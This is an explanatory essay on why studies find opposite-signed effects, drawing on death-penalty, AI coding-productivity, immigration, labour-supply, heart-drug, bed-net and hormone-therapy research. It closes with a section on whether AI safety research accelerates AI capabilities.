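Researchers also disagreed about how to measure the risk of execution. A chapter of the National Academies report gives an example. Each execution seems to save 4.4 lives if researchers divide recent executions by death sentences from seven years earlier, but seems to lead to 1.2 more deaths if they use sentences from one year earlier. The seven-year figure is closer to how long prisoners wait, but it seems unlikely that would-be murderers know how many people were condemned seven years ago. Nobody has shown that they think about either ratio. The data also contained little variation, since states carried out no executions in 86 per cent of state-years, and only 11 states changed the legal status of the death penalty after the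 halt ended.

### The same murder rates under different assumptions

Manski and Pepper (2011) used a much simpler dataset. No state could execute anyone in 1975, and by 1977 thirty-two states had valid death-penalty laws. Over those two years, the murder rate fell from 10.3 to 9.7 per 100,000 people in those states and from 8.0 to 6.9 in the rest.

These four numbers give three estimates of the laws' effect. Comparing the adopting states with themselves over time gives −0.6, which is right if nothing else that affects murder changed. Comparing the two groups in 1977 gives +2.8, which is right if the groups would have had the same murder rate under the same law. Subtracting the change in the other states from the change in the adopting states gives +0.5, which is right for the adopting states if both groups would have followed the same trend without the laws.

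Manski and Pepper then applied the method from the job-training example. Murder rates in individual states ranged from 0.8 to 32.8 in those two years, so they assumed that no missing rate was above 35 per 100,000. The range of possible effects in 1977 is then 35 wide and contains zero. They added assumptions step by step, and each row here keeps those above it:

| Assumption | Effect on murders per 100,000 people |
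| --- | --- |
| Missing rates lie between 0 and 35 | −19.8 to +15.2 |
| The laws' effect was the same in 1975 and 1977 | −9.6 to +15.2 |
| Murder had no national trend of its own between the two years | −2.8 to +7.7 |
| Missing rates lie between 2 and 15 | −2.2 to +1.7 |

Even the last range contains both signs. Getting a single sign requires knowing how the murder rate would have changed between 1975 and 1977 if no law had changed. Manski and Pepper show this most clearly when they assume that the laws had the same effect in all four regions of the country. Under that assumption, the laws raised the murder rate by 0.4 per 100,000 if it would otherwise have fallen by 1.0, and lowered it by 1.6 if it would otherwise have risen by 1.0.

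The states without new laws are the obvious guide to that trend, and the murder rate fell there by 1.1. This suggests that the laws slightly increased murder in the adopting states, by the 0.5 given above. The evidence is weak because changes in individual states over the same two years ranged from a fall of 5.0 to a rise of 2.9. The estimate also applies only to the adopting states. For the country as a whole, the same assumption allows any effect from −1.9 to +8.3, since nobody knows how the other states would have responded to a death penalty. Manski and Pepper don't endorse any of the assumptions and argue that the data can't settle the debate unless people first agree on which ones to accept.

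### AI coding tools: from slower to faster

Two studies can also disagree because the effect itself has changed. An AI tool can save a programmer time by writing code and finding information, but she may also spend time writing instructions, waiting and checking the results. As the tools improve, the time saved can grow and the time spent can shrink until a net slowdown becomes a net speedup.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) describes a randomised trial that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran from February to June 2025. The 16 developers in the trial had worked on their software projects for five years on average. They listed 246 real tasks, averaging about two hours each, and the researchers randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task with equal odds. Most of those who used AI worked with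 the code editor Cursor and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

Before starting, the developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24 per cent. Afterwards they believed AI had cut it by 20 per cent. Tasks actually took 19 per cent longer when the developers could use AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 per cent).

The researchers labelled screen recordings of 74 tasks to see how developers spent their time. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up. They spent 9 per cent of their time reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output and 4 per cent waiting for it. They also spent time writing prompts and were idle somewhat more often. They accepted fewer than 44 per cent of the AI's suggestions. Both mechanisms were therefore at work, and AI added more time than it saved.

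The trial's result also depends on which outcome is measured. When developers could use AI, they wrote 47 per cent more lines of code for each hour they had expected a task to take, so a researcher who counted lines would have reported a large gain. Becker and colleagues avoided this by defining the tasks before random assignment and measuring the time taken to finish them.

Becker and colleagues found that AI slowed down experts working on large, old projects, and that the slowdown was greater on tasks the developers knew well. They did not claim that AI slowed down programmers in general, and they thought newcomers or people starting a small project might gain a lot. Their result is compatible with an earlier experiment by Sida Peng and colleagues, which found a 56 per cent speed-up when programmers wrote a simple web server from scratch.

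METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, including agents that can work through a task on their own. It had 57 developers, 10 of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported that AI cut task time by 18 per cent for the returning developers, with a confidence interval from a 38 per cent cut to a 9 per cent increase. For the new recruits the cut was 4 per cent, with an interval from a 15 per cent cut to a 9 per cent increase. Neither result is statistically significant. But the change from a 19 per cent slowdown in the first trial to an 18 per cent speedup among returning developers is roughly 2.4 times its standard error, if we treat the two estimates as independent, so chance alone probably doesn't explain it.

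METR considers the new data very weak evidence about the size of the speed-up, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50 per cent of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without it. One said he avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but would take him 20.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Nine take 2 hours each with or without AI, and the tenth takes 2 hours with AI and 20 without. AI cuts the total from 38 hours to 20, a saving of 47 per cent. If the developer withholds the tenth task from a trial to avoid doing it without AI, the trial will show no saving. It then measures the effect of AI only on tasks that people are still willing to do without it. METR concluded that the true speed-up was probably larger than its estimates.

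Withheld tasks can't explain why the sign changed, since they bias the estimate towards a slowdown. Other problems could bias it in either direction. Some developers worked on something else while an agent ran, which made their hours hard to record. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have changed who took part. Still, the sign most likely changed because the tools got better.

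METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that avoids the problem of withheld tasks by giving everyone the same job, making a script for training an AI model run faster. Each participant had eight hours and was randomly assigned one of two Anthropic models. People with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast. Nobody worked without AI, so the pilot measures the gain from a better model and can't be compared directly with the two earlier trials.

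METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines a different outcome, how much AI is speeding up a whole company's research and development. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it, and METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

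## Why do researchers with the same data find opposite signs?

Studies that estimate different quantities can find opposite signs and both be right, but researchers also disagree when they share one dataset and one question. In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) gave 161 researchers in 73 teams the same data and asked them to test whether immigration lowers public support for social policies such as pensions and unemployment benefits. Immigration could lower support if voters don't want to pay for benefits that go to newcomers, or raise it if voters fear losing their jobs to newcomers and want more protection.

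### One dataset, 1,253 estimates

The teams received answers from up to five survey rounds in 31 countries between 1985 and 2016. Six questions asked whether the government should provide things like health care, housing and jobs. The teams also had yearly figures for the stock of immigrants (their share of the population) and the flow (the net change). They began by reproducing a well-known study by David Brady and Ryan Finnigan that had mostly found no effect. Then each team designed its own test and filed a plan before running it. Everyone who finished became a co-author whatever they found, so nobody needed a striking result.

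The 71 teams that produced numbers submitted 1,253 estimates. A quarter were negative and statistically significant, 16.9 per cent were positive and significant, and the rest were not distinguishable from zero. Some teams drew separate conclusions for stock and flow, which made 89 conclusions in all. The teams rejected the hypothesis in 54 of these, supported it in 23, and in 12 judged that the data could not test it.

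Breznau and colleagues then recorded 166 decisions behind the estimates, such as which countries a team included and which statistical method it used. They analysed the 107 that at least three teams had made. These decisions explained 2.6 per cent of the variation in the estimates, so knowing them barely helped to predict a team's estimates. The researchers' expertise and beliefs explained at most another 1.2 per cent.

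Engzell (2023) objected in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight* that the teams had tested several hypotheses, not one, because support for pensions and support for job creation are different outcomes. Most of the estimates were also close to zero, in line with the study the teams had reproduced. Breznau and Rinke (2023) reported in *Reply to Engzell* that differences between teams made up 11.2 per cent of the total variance. Nearly nine-tenths of the variance was therefore among estimates from the same team, which supports Engzell's point. But the teams still reached different conclusions, which are what most readers remember from a paper.

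In an earlier exercise, 29 teams tested whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Auspurg and Brüderl (2021), in *Has the Credibility of the Social Sciences Been Credibly Destroyed?*, argue that the teams' results differed mainly because the research question was unclear. A clearer question would probably have narrowed the spread of results in the immigration study too, though Breznau and Rinke think there isn't yet enough evidence to know by how much.

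### How small choices reverse a small effect

Suppose the employer from the earlier example has records of a pay rise, and analysing them involves ten choices, such as which months to compare and whether to adjust for age. Each choice has two defensible options. One raises the estimate by 0.8 minutes a week and the other lowers it by 0.8. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to do the analysis, and together the ten choices can move an estimate by up to 8 minutes:

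| Effect | True size in minutes | Range of estimates | Analyses with the wrong sign |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Substitution effect | +10 | +2 to +18 | 0 |
| Income effect | −9 | −17 to −1 | 0 |
| Net effect | +1 | −7 to +9 | 386 |

Every analysis gives the right sign for both components, but 38 per cent of them give the wrong sign for the net effect. This happens whenever at least six of an analysis's ten choices lower the estimate. More records would reduce sampling error but wouldn't change the shifts caused by those choices. With enough records, all 1,024 estimates would be statistically significant, 638 of them positive and 386 negative.

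In this example, anyone who knew a team's ten choices could work out its estimate exactly. Breznau and colleagues could not do this with real teams, possibly because real choices interact. For example, an estimate might be positive if a team uses the stock of immigrants and all countries, or the flow and rich countries only, and negative for the other two pairings. Knowing only one of the two choices would then not help predict the sign. Breznau and colleagues searched for such pairs and found none that improved their predictions, but they had more than 5,500 possible pairs and only 71 teams, so they could easily have missed some.

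### Did the teams find what they already believed?

A researcher with many defensible analyses to choose from may favour those that give the answer she expects. If she expects the pay rise to reduce hours and tries the 1,024 analyses at random, she has a 91 per cent chance of finding a negative estimate within five attempts. She need not be dishonest to stop at that estimate, because an analysis that gives the expected answer looks like one that has worked.

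Before the researchers in the immigration study analysed any data, they rated from 0 to 6 whether their country should make its immigration laws tougher or relax them. Breznau and colleagues found that these views did not predict the results. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, reanalysed the same records and found that they did. They argue that the first analysis had adjusted for each team's choice of method. If views affect results through the choice of method, this adjustment hides that effect.

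They classed 31 teams as pro-immigration, 31 as moderate and 9 as anti-immigration. They expressed each estimate as the change in the share of people who support a social programme when immigrants' share of the population rises by one percentage point. The average was +1.4 points for pro-immigration teams and −1.9 for anti-immigration teams. Adjusting for the teams' size, experience and academic disciplines widened this 3.3-point gap to 8.5 points, with a standard error of 3.1. The adjusted gap is large, since the middle 80 per cent of all estimates span about 12 points.

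Five choices seemed to matter most:

- whether to combine the survey questions into one score
- whether to measure immigration as a stock or a flow
- whether to include every country
- whether to include the 2016 survey
- whether to use a model with a separate level for each country and year

Borjas and Breznau calculate that combinations of these choices account for 68 per cent of the gap. This figure may be too high, because they gave each combination the average result of the teams that used it. If only one team used a combination, that team's result helps to explain itself.

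Borjas and Breznau acknowledge that nine anti-immigration teams are few, that their confidence intervals are often wide and that some researchers may have hidden unpopular views. A more damaging criticism concerns the adjustment for discipline. It in effect compares teams with others of the same disciplinary make-up, so it left out four teams whose make-up no other team shared. *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding* (Auspurg and Brüderl, 2026) argues that this was a coding error that removed 80 data points that contradict the ideology hypothesis, and that the gap is no longer statistically significant once they are restored. Borjas and Breznau reject the criticism in their reply, *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* (2026).

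The study is weak evidence that the teams' views shaped their results, because the unadjusted gap is small and the larger one depends on how researchers classify four teams. The dispute also does not show that the teams were unbiased, since a sample with nine anti-immigration teams could easily miss a modest bias.

### When neither sign looks like a mistake

People check their work more carefully when a result surprises them, though perhaps not by much. Ferman and Finamor (2025), in *There must be an error here! Experimental evidence on coding errors' biases*, tested this on applicants for research jobs at the World Bank. The applicants first read about six trials in which teaching pupils at their own level had raised test scores. They then analysed data from an invented trial of the same kind, with a true effect of about zero. The data used 99 for missing test scores, and applicants who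 forgot to remove the 99s got a clear effect. Ferman and Finamor randomly decided whether this false effect was positive, as the applicants expected, or negative.

When the false effect was positive, 7.8 per cent of applicants spotted the mistake. The share was about 1.4 percentage points (18 per cent) higher when the effect was negative, a difference on the edge of statistical significance. That estimate relies partly on a comparison that Ferman and Finamor thought of only after running the experiment. The comparison they had planned gave a rise of 1.0 point with a standard error of 2.0, far from significant.

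Even this weak safeguard disappears when mechanisms oppose each other. An economist who finds that higher pay increases hours can cite the substitution effect, and one who finds the reverse can cite the income effect. Neither has much reason to recheck the code, so mistakes in both directions survive. Temporary pay increases should be different, because standard theory predicts only longer hours. But when Camerer and colleagues found a negative elasticity for taxi drivers, the idea of a daily income target made it look like a discovery about drivers. Farber later found the opposite sign in his data.

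More than 90 per cent of the applicants missed the mistake even when the result should have surprised them, so the loss of that surprise probably explains only a little of the disagreement in a field. But mistakes are common enough to matter. They caused some of the failures in the opening task of the immigration study, when researchers only had to reproduce Brady and Finnigan's result. DeZIM, a German research institute, reports that researchers who worked under transparent conditions matched the result's sign and significance 95.7 per cent of the time, and those with less information did so 89.3 per cent of the time.

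### When theory allows only one sign

Fields with a single accepted sign have a different problem. In standard theory, the Frisch elasticity, the response of work to a temporary or expected pay change, can't be negative. A researcher who gets a negative estimate will suspect her data or model, and may never report it. The missing estimates distort the published record, which is a form of publication bias.

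Suppose the true elasticity is 0.2. Studies with a standard error of 0.05 almost never give a negative estimate, so their published average is 0.2. Studies with a standard error of 0.6 give a negative estimate 37 per cent of the time. If researchers leave all the negative estimates unpublished, the remaining estimates from these studies average 0.56. The published literature therefore exaggerates the elasticity most where studies are least precise, even if every published estimate is reported honestly.

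Elminejad, Havranek and colleagues (2024), in *Intertemporal Substitution in Labor Supply*, collected 709 estimates of how many hours people work and 762 of whether they work at all. Both sets average about 0.5. As in the example, less precise studies reported larger elasticities. To estimate what the average would be without the bias, Elminejad and colleagues fitted the line

estimate = corrected average + b × standard error

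For the decision to work, b was about 2, so published estimates would average about twice their standard errors, and tend to look significant, even if the true elasticity were zero. Corrected averages from this and other methods range from 0.06 to 0.37, and Elminejad and colleagues consider 0.25 reasonable. The results for hours were similar.

They also found that the number of published estimates jumps where the t-statistic (the estimate divided by its standard error) passes zero, but not where it reaches 1.96 and the result becomes significant. Researchers and journals therefore seem to have filtered out estimates with the wrong sign more than insignificant ones.

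Publication bias and study design both distorted the estimates. Estimates from events such as tax holidays, which change pay for reasons unrelated to the workers, averaged 0.21 for the decision to work, compared with 0.51 in other studies of individuals. After allowing for both distortions, Elminejad and colleagues put the elasticity at 0.2 for hours, close to zero for the decision to work and about 0.25 in total.

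Keane, who puts the Frisch elasticity near 1 or higher, would dispute this. Keane and Timothy Neal showed that a common statistical method, which predicts wages from an outside influence on them, can link large estimates to large standard errors even if nobody hides results. Elminejad and colleagues responded with a method that doesn't rely on that link. It gave 0.37 for the decision to work, their highest corrected figure but still below the published average. Keane's other argument, that most studies ignore what workers learn on the job, is harder to answer this way because correcting for unpublished estimates can't fix a flaw that published and unpublished estimates share.

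This kind of bias can affect a net sign too. The Hicks elasticity can't be negative in theory either, and the estimates in Keane's survey average 0.31. If publication bias had doubled that average, the true figure would be about 0.16, and an income effect of −0.16, as in the Texas and Illinois trial, would cancel it. With the published average, the same income effect would still leave higher pay clearly increasing work.

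Fields that accept both signs should suffer less from this bias. Doucouliagos and Stanley (2008), in *Theory Competition and Selectivity*, proposed that selective reporting is weaker where theories predict a wide range of outcomes and worse where they agree on one sign. The published version, *Are All Economic Facts Greatly Exaggerated?* (2011), supports this link with evidence from more than 3,500 studies in 87 areas of economics. The Marshall elasticity fits the pattern. Keane's list includes both positive and negative estimates, so researchers evidently felt free to publish either sign.

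That freedom makes the average more trustworthy but doesn't settle the sign. If journals still prefer significant results, small estimates on both sides of zero go unpublished, and readers see large effects in opposite directions, some of them with the wrong sign (type S errors).

### What the usual remedies leave untouched

Preregistration means filing an analysis plan before seeing the data. It makes it harder to try many analyses and report only the most striking. *The multiplicity of analysis strategies jeopardizes replicability* describes that strategy as highly effective for researchers with small datasets. Preregistration also lets readers see which comparison came first, as in Ferman and Finamor's experiment. But the teams in the immigration study filed plans, and their results still differed widely. If 1,024 employers each preregistered a different analysis from the example, 386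 would still report the wrong sign.

Preregistration works best for experiments, where the data don't exist yet. Most research on pay and taxes uses existing records, and Elminejad and colleagues expect that many researchers who use such records would write their plans after inspecting the data or even running a first analysis. A plan also doesn't oblige anyone to publish the result, unless a journal agrees to accept the paper before the results are known.

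Researchers can instead run every defensible analysis and report them all. This would show that the sign of the employer's net effect depends on the choice of analysis, while the signs of its two components are stable. But 638 positive results out of 1,024 don't mean that the effect has a 62 per cent chance of being positive. The share depends on which analyses the researchers include, and the analyses can all be wrong if they leave out the same important influence.

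The dispute over ideological bias among immigration researchers shows how much the choice of analyses matters. Borjas and Breznau ran 883 versions of their analysis, combining the options already used in their paper, and found a significant effect of ideology at the 10 per cent level in 88 per cent of them. Auspurg and Brüderl ran 84 versions, with different ways of classifying disciplines and weighting the estimates. *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, a blog post about their comment, reports that 81 of these showed no significant effect and that the other three were the original version and two close variants. Each side could therefore say that its finding held in most of its tests. Auspurg has also warned that unjustified models can drown out justified ones, so running more models doesn't make a result more reliable.

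Artificial intelligence will make such exercises easier to run, but Borjas and Breznau worry that it will also help researchers search for the analysis that confirms what they believe.

When opponents run a study together, they agree on the data and the test before they see the result. This prevents either side from choosing a method for its result, and they have to define what they disagree about. For example, Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported in 2010 that Americans' day-to-day happiness stopped rising above a household income of about $75,000, while Matthew Killingsworth later found that it kept rising. Kahneman and Killingsworth reanalysed Killingsworth's data together in 2023, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as mediator. They found that happiness levelled off only among roughly the least happy fifth of people and kept rising for the rest.

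That dispute was well suited to a joint study because the data were sufficient to resolve it once both sides had agreed to split the sample. Agreement can't make up for missing information. Two researchers who both accepted Manski's bounds on the effect of the death penalty would still have a range that includes both signs. Borjas, Breznau, Auspurg and Brüderl could settle in advance how to classify the disciplines, but they would still have only nine anti-immigration teams.

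## Which disputes of this kind were settled, and how?

When existing data can't determine the sign, researchers can sometimes collect new data that can. Randomised trials largely settled two disputes about opposing mechanisms, one over drugs for irregular heartbeats and the other over whether to charge for malaria nets. Another trial, of hormone therapy after menopause, gave a clear answer for its participants as a whole but not for the younger ones.

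### Heart drugs

Many people have premature heartbeats after a heart attack, and those who do are more likely to die suddenly. In the 1980s, doctors therefore prescribed encainide and flecainide, which suppress premature beats. But these drugs can also provoke dangerous rhythms. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*, a case report and literature review, notes that safety data had linked flecainide to such rhythms by 1985, especially in people with heart disease. Doctors had evidence of both mechanisms, but no randomised trial had measured the drugs' effect on deaths.

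Maloney writes in *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1989) that advertisements in medical journals played down the danger. By the spring of 1989, the manufacturers estimated that more than 200,000 Americans were taking one of the two drugs.

The trial named in Maloney's title began in 1987. It enrolled people who had survived a heart attack and had at least six premature beats an hour but few or no symptoms. Researchers first tested whether encainide, flecainide or moricizine suppressed each patient's premature beats. This worked for 1,727 of 2,309 patients, and only they entered the main trial, which randomly assigned them to a drug or a placebo. The design favoured the drugs because it excluded everyone whose premature beats had not responded.

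Encainide and flecainide suppressed premature heartbeats but increased deaths. The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) records that, over an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on either drug died (7.7 per cent), against 22 of the 725 on placebo (3.0 per cent). That is one extra death for every 22 people treated, and a relative risk of 2.5 (confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5).

An effect this large is easy to detect. By the sample-size formula, the trial needed about 365 people per group for 80 per cent power. If the drugs had added a tenth as many deaths, it would have needed about 23,000.

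NEJM Journal Watch (1991) gives the final count as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo. Deaths from irregular rhythms accounted for much of the gap (43 against 16), but other heart deaths were also more common on the drugs (17 against 5), and the researchers could not explain why. They settled the net sign without working out the mechanism behind all of the harm. Non-fatal problems, such as repeat heart attacks and heart failure, were about equally common in both groups, so a trial that counted only those would have missed the danger.

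An independent board reviewed the results on 11 April 1989, and by 26 April they were on the front page of the *New York Times*. Maloney describes doctors who were angry that they had learned the news from the press, and asks whether the trial's design was adequate. But the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the manufacturers had already urged doctors to stop using the drugs for milder rhythm problems. Moricizine had shown no significant difference at that point, but its follow-up trial also stopped early because more patients died on the drug.

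The trial's answer covers a narrow group of patients. The *Preliminary report* says nobody knew whether the answer applied to others, and *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors later extended it to people with heart conditions the trial had not studied.

### Charging for bed nets

Nets treated with insecticide protect the people who sleep under them, and they also protect neighbours by killing mosquitoes. In the 2000s, aid organisations disagreed about whether to give them away. Supporters of a small charge argued that it would keep nets from people who wouldn't use them, and that buyers would use a net more because they had paid for it. Opponents argued that it would put off people who needed one. Both could be right, because

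share of people protected = share who get a net × share of those who use it

and a price could lower the first number and raise the second.

Cohen and Dupas (2010), in *Free Distribution or Cost-Sharing?*, measured how price affected both the uptake and the use of bed nets at 20 clinics for pregnant women in western Kenya. Four clinics offered no nets, and the rest were randomly assigned to give them away or sell them at 10, 20 or 40 Kenyan shillings. The highest price, about $0.60, was a tenth of the full cost. Researchers later made unannounced home visits to 226 women to check whether the net was hanging.

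Ninety-nine per cent of women took a net when it was free, and 41 per cent did when it cost 40 shillings. Women who bought nets at that price were about 10 percentage points more likely to use them than women who got them free, but the standard error was 13.5 points, so the true difference could have had either sign.

Among women offered free nets, 65 per cent were using one at the home visit. If every woman who paid 40 shillings had used her net, only 41 per cent of those offered that price would have been using one. The fall in demand was too large for any rise in use to cancel it, so Cohen and Dupas could settle the sign despite an imprecise estimate of one component.

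They estimated that 15 per cent of women were protected when nets were priced at 40 shillings. That figure is probably too low, because their calculation included every woman who had not bought a net but only the buyers selected for a home visit. Multiplying the 41 per cent who bought a net by a usage rate of about 75 per cent gives roughly 30 per cent, still less than half the figure for free nets.

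Cohen and Dupas also tested whether paying itself makes people use a net. Some women who had agreed to buy a net won a surprise discount, which could make it free. All the women had been willing to pay the same price, so any difference in use would come from the payment. Those who paid were no more likely to use their nets, though the sample was small. Women who bought nets at higher prices were also no more likely than other pregnant women in the area to have anaemia, a common sign of malaria, so higher prices did not direct nets to those who needed them most.

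The trial did not count deaths, so Cohen and Dupas estimated them with a model, under nine combinations of assumptions about how well nets protect users and neighbours. Free nets saved more children than 40-shilling nets in all nine, for example 38 against 16 for every 1,000 pregnant women under the most favourable assumptions. The cost per life saved was much closer. It was lower for free nets in five of the nine cases and higher in four. The estimates therefore clearly favour free nets if the goal is to save as many lives as possible, but they don't settle which price saves the most lives per dollar.

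The result also depends on the product. Kenyans already knew and valued bed nets after years of advertising. In Zambia, Nava Ashraf, James Berry and Jesse Shapiro found that households that paid more for a water disinfectant were more likely to be using it two weeks later, though none of them got it free. Another argument for charging was that free nets would drive shops out of the market, which Cohen and Dupas did not measure.

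Still, J-PAL's *Free bednets to fight malaria*, from a network of researchers who run such trials, reports that a similar study of the general population found much higher coverage with free nets a year later. IPA, a research organisation that worked with Cohen and Dupas, says the British government cited their study in 2009 when calling for an end to fees for health products in poor countries.

### Hormone therapy after menopause

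Hormone therapy replaces some of the oestrogen that women lose at menopause. It strengthens bones and improves cholesterol, but it can cause blood clots and breast cancer. More than 40 studies that compared users with non-users found 40 to 50 per cent less heart disease among users, according to *Advances in hormone replacement therapy*. These studies could not separate the effect of the hormones from the effects of other differences between the women, such as income or exercise.

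The Women's Health Initiative, a large American research programme, tested the most common combined pill in a randomised trial. The Writing Group for the Women's Health Initiative Investigators (2002), in *Risks and Benefits of Estrogen Plus Progestin in Healthy Postmenopausal Women*, reported results for 16,608 women aged 50 to 79. The trial was due to last 8.5 years but stopped after an average of 5.2. For every 10,000 women who took the pill for a year, the changes were:

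| Outcome | Extra or fewer cases |
| --- | --- |
| Heart disease | 7 more |
| Stroke | 8 more |
| Blood clots in the lungs | 8 more |
| Breast cancer | 8 more |
| Bowel cancer | 6 fewer |
| Hip fracture | 5 fewer |

To measure the net effect, the researchers had defined a "global index" that counted the first event each woman had from a list of these events, womb cancer and death from other causes. The pill added 19 such events per 10,000 women a year, or about one per 100 women over the trial. Total deaths did not differ noticeably. The Writing Group concluded that women should not take this pill to prevent chronic disease.

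But two-thirds of the participants were 60 or older, and most women who start hormones do so around menopause. Later analyses divided the participants by years since menopause. The relative risk of heart disease on the combined pill was 0.89 for women less than ten years past menopause, 1.22 for those 10 to 19 years past it and 1.71 for those 20 or more years past it. A companion trial tested oestrogen alone in women who had had a hysterectomy. The relative risk of a heart attack or death from heart disease in that trial was 0.63 for women in their fifties, 0.94 for those in their sixties and 1.11 for those in their seventies.

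These figures fit the timing hypothesis, which holds that oestrogen protects healthy arteries but does harm once they are diseased. *A Reappraisal of Women's Health Initiative Estrogen-Alone Trial* cites support from experiments on monkeys and scans that showed less calcium in the arteries of women in their fifties who had taken oestrogen. But it reports that a separate four-year trial in newly menopausal women found no significant difference in their arteries. *Cardiovascular health and the menopausal woman* goes beyond the evidence when it takes the age pattern as proof that oestrogen alone protects the heart and attributes the combined pill's results to its other ingredient, a progestin.

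Younger women rarely develop heart disease, so a trial needs many of them to detect an effect of hormones. If 1 per cent would develop it over five years without hormones, and hormones cut that risk by 11 per cent (a relative risk of 0.89), a trial would need about 121,000 women per group to detect the difference with 80 per cent power. The combined-pill trial had 2,839 women in their fifties on hormones.

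Official advice has changed anyway. *Contemporary hormone therapy does not worsen cardiovascular risk* (Swain, 2026) reports that the FDA removed its most prominent warning from hormone products in November 2025. It also describes a long-term study that found no increase in heart attacks, strokes, clots or deaths among women aged 45 to 59 on hormones. That is reassuring, but it doesn't establish the benefit that the timing hypothesis predicts. *FDA Revises Warning Labels for Three More Menopause Patches* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that warnings about heart disease and breast cancer remain elsewhere on the labels of those products.

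CBS News' *New guidelines back use of hormone therapy for menopause, perimenopause symptoms* (2026) reports that a leading American organisation of obstetricians and gynaecologists now recommends hormones for many women with symptoms such as hot flushes. This doesn't contradict the 2002 result. The trial was about preventing disease, so its global index left out hot flushes and did not count the benefit of symptom relief for, say, a woman of 52 who can't sleep.

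### Six conditions that helped

| Condition | Heart drugs | Bed nets | Hormones, all participants | Hormones, younger women |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Researchers measured the final outcome | Yes, deaths | No, use of nets | Yes, disease and deaths | Yes, but few cases |
| Chance decided who got the treatment | Yes | Yes, by clinic | Yes | Yes |
| The net effect was large | Yes | Yes | No | Probably not |
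| Results came quickly | Ten months | Three to ten weeks | Five years | No |
| The treatment stayed the same | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not since the trial |
| People agreed on what counted as harm | Yes | Mostly | Yes, for prevention | No |

Few cases meet all six conditions. The bed-net trial did not need to count deaths because earlier trials had found that nets cut child deaths by at least a fifth where malaria is the leading cause of death. In the heart-drug case, premature beats predicted death, but nobody had shown that suppressing them saved lives, so only a count of deaths could settle the matter.

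Large effects can usually be detected quickly, because they show up after few events. The effects in the Women's Health Initiative were smaller, so the trial needed thousands of participants and five years, and even that was not enough to settle the question for younger women. Many of them now use patches and other products that the trial didn't test, so a larger trial of the old hormone pill would be relevant to fewer women.

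The net effect of higher pay on hours worked is hard to settle mainly because it is close to zero and people can take years to change jobs. Researchers could establish that seat-belt laws reduced total deaths even without random assignment, because belts protect so well, but the laws' effect on pedestrians is too small to determine.

### Were these cases chosen because they were settled?

All three disputes were settled, which limits what anyone can learn from them. They have features in common, but disputes that dragged on may have the same features. Three cases also can't show how much each condition matters, and a different three might suggest a different list. The six conditions are only a plausible reading of a few examples.

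Some evidence suggests that the heart-drug trial was not unusual. *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* found 396 trials that contradicted established medical practice, including the Women's Health Initiative. But the review's list leaves out trials that were too small or too short to settle anything, so we can't use it to estimate how often a randomised trial ends a dispute.

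A better test would take disputes that were open in, say, 1990 and score each one on the six conditions without looking at how it turned out. If the disputes with high scores were settled more often, the conditions would deserve more trust. The size of the net effect would still be hard to use for prediction, because researchers can choose to count deaths or to assign a treatment at random, but they usually don't know how large the effect is until they have measured it.

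## Does AI safety research do more to speed up AI or to make it safe?

In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train AI systems on human judgements. In the version that chatbots use, people compare two of a model's answers and choose the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices, and developers train the first model to give answers that the second rates highly. This method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), teaches chatbots to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. It also makes them easier to sell. OpenAI used it to build ChatGPT, which led other companies to spend far more on AI.

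Safety research aims to make AI systems behave as intended and to prevent serious harm from them. As reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) shows, it can make a system of a given power less dangerous, but it can also bring more powerful systems sooner, leaving less time to prepare for them. Nobody has measured the net effect.

### How safety research can speed up AI

Some methods make a model both safer and more useful. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) cites Constitutional AI, an Anthropic method in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answers to fit a list of written principles. More often, making a model safer may make it less useful. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives the example that models that reason in words people can read are easier to check but may perform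 worse. It says the usual remedy is to make the safe design perform better, so some safety research deliberately tries to improve AI capabilities.

Understanding how models work may also help people build better ones. H3, a language-model architecture published in 2022, was tested by its designers on simple memory tasks that safety researchers had used to study the inner workings of existing models. There is little evidence that such research has improved the leading models much.

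Safety also makes AI worth buying. A hospital won't use a model that invents drug doses. If safety researchers fix that problem, hospitals will pay for the model, and the developer can spend the money on a more powerful one. Safer models may also lead developers to take more risks, as Peltzman argued safer cars do with drivers.

### Does safety research need the most powerful models?

Safety research mainly helps people find and fix a model's faults before they cause serious harm. Leading AI companies argue that they must build powerful models to do this well. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that safety research has to include the most advanced systems, and OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, wrote that the company's best safety work had come from its most capable models. If they are right, progress in capabilities partly helps safety, and slowing it would slow safety research too.

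A 2026 analysis tested this claim on 477 safety papers and blog posts from 2019 to 2025. It used a language model to assess whether each main result could have been reached without the most advanced AI of its day. Only 2.7 per cent of the results needed it. For another 32.9 per cent, stronger models improved the work but weaker ones were enough to establish the result. The remaining 64.4 per cent used weaker models or none at all.

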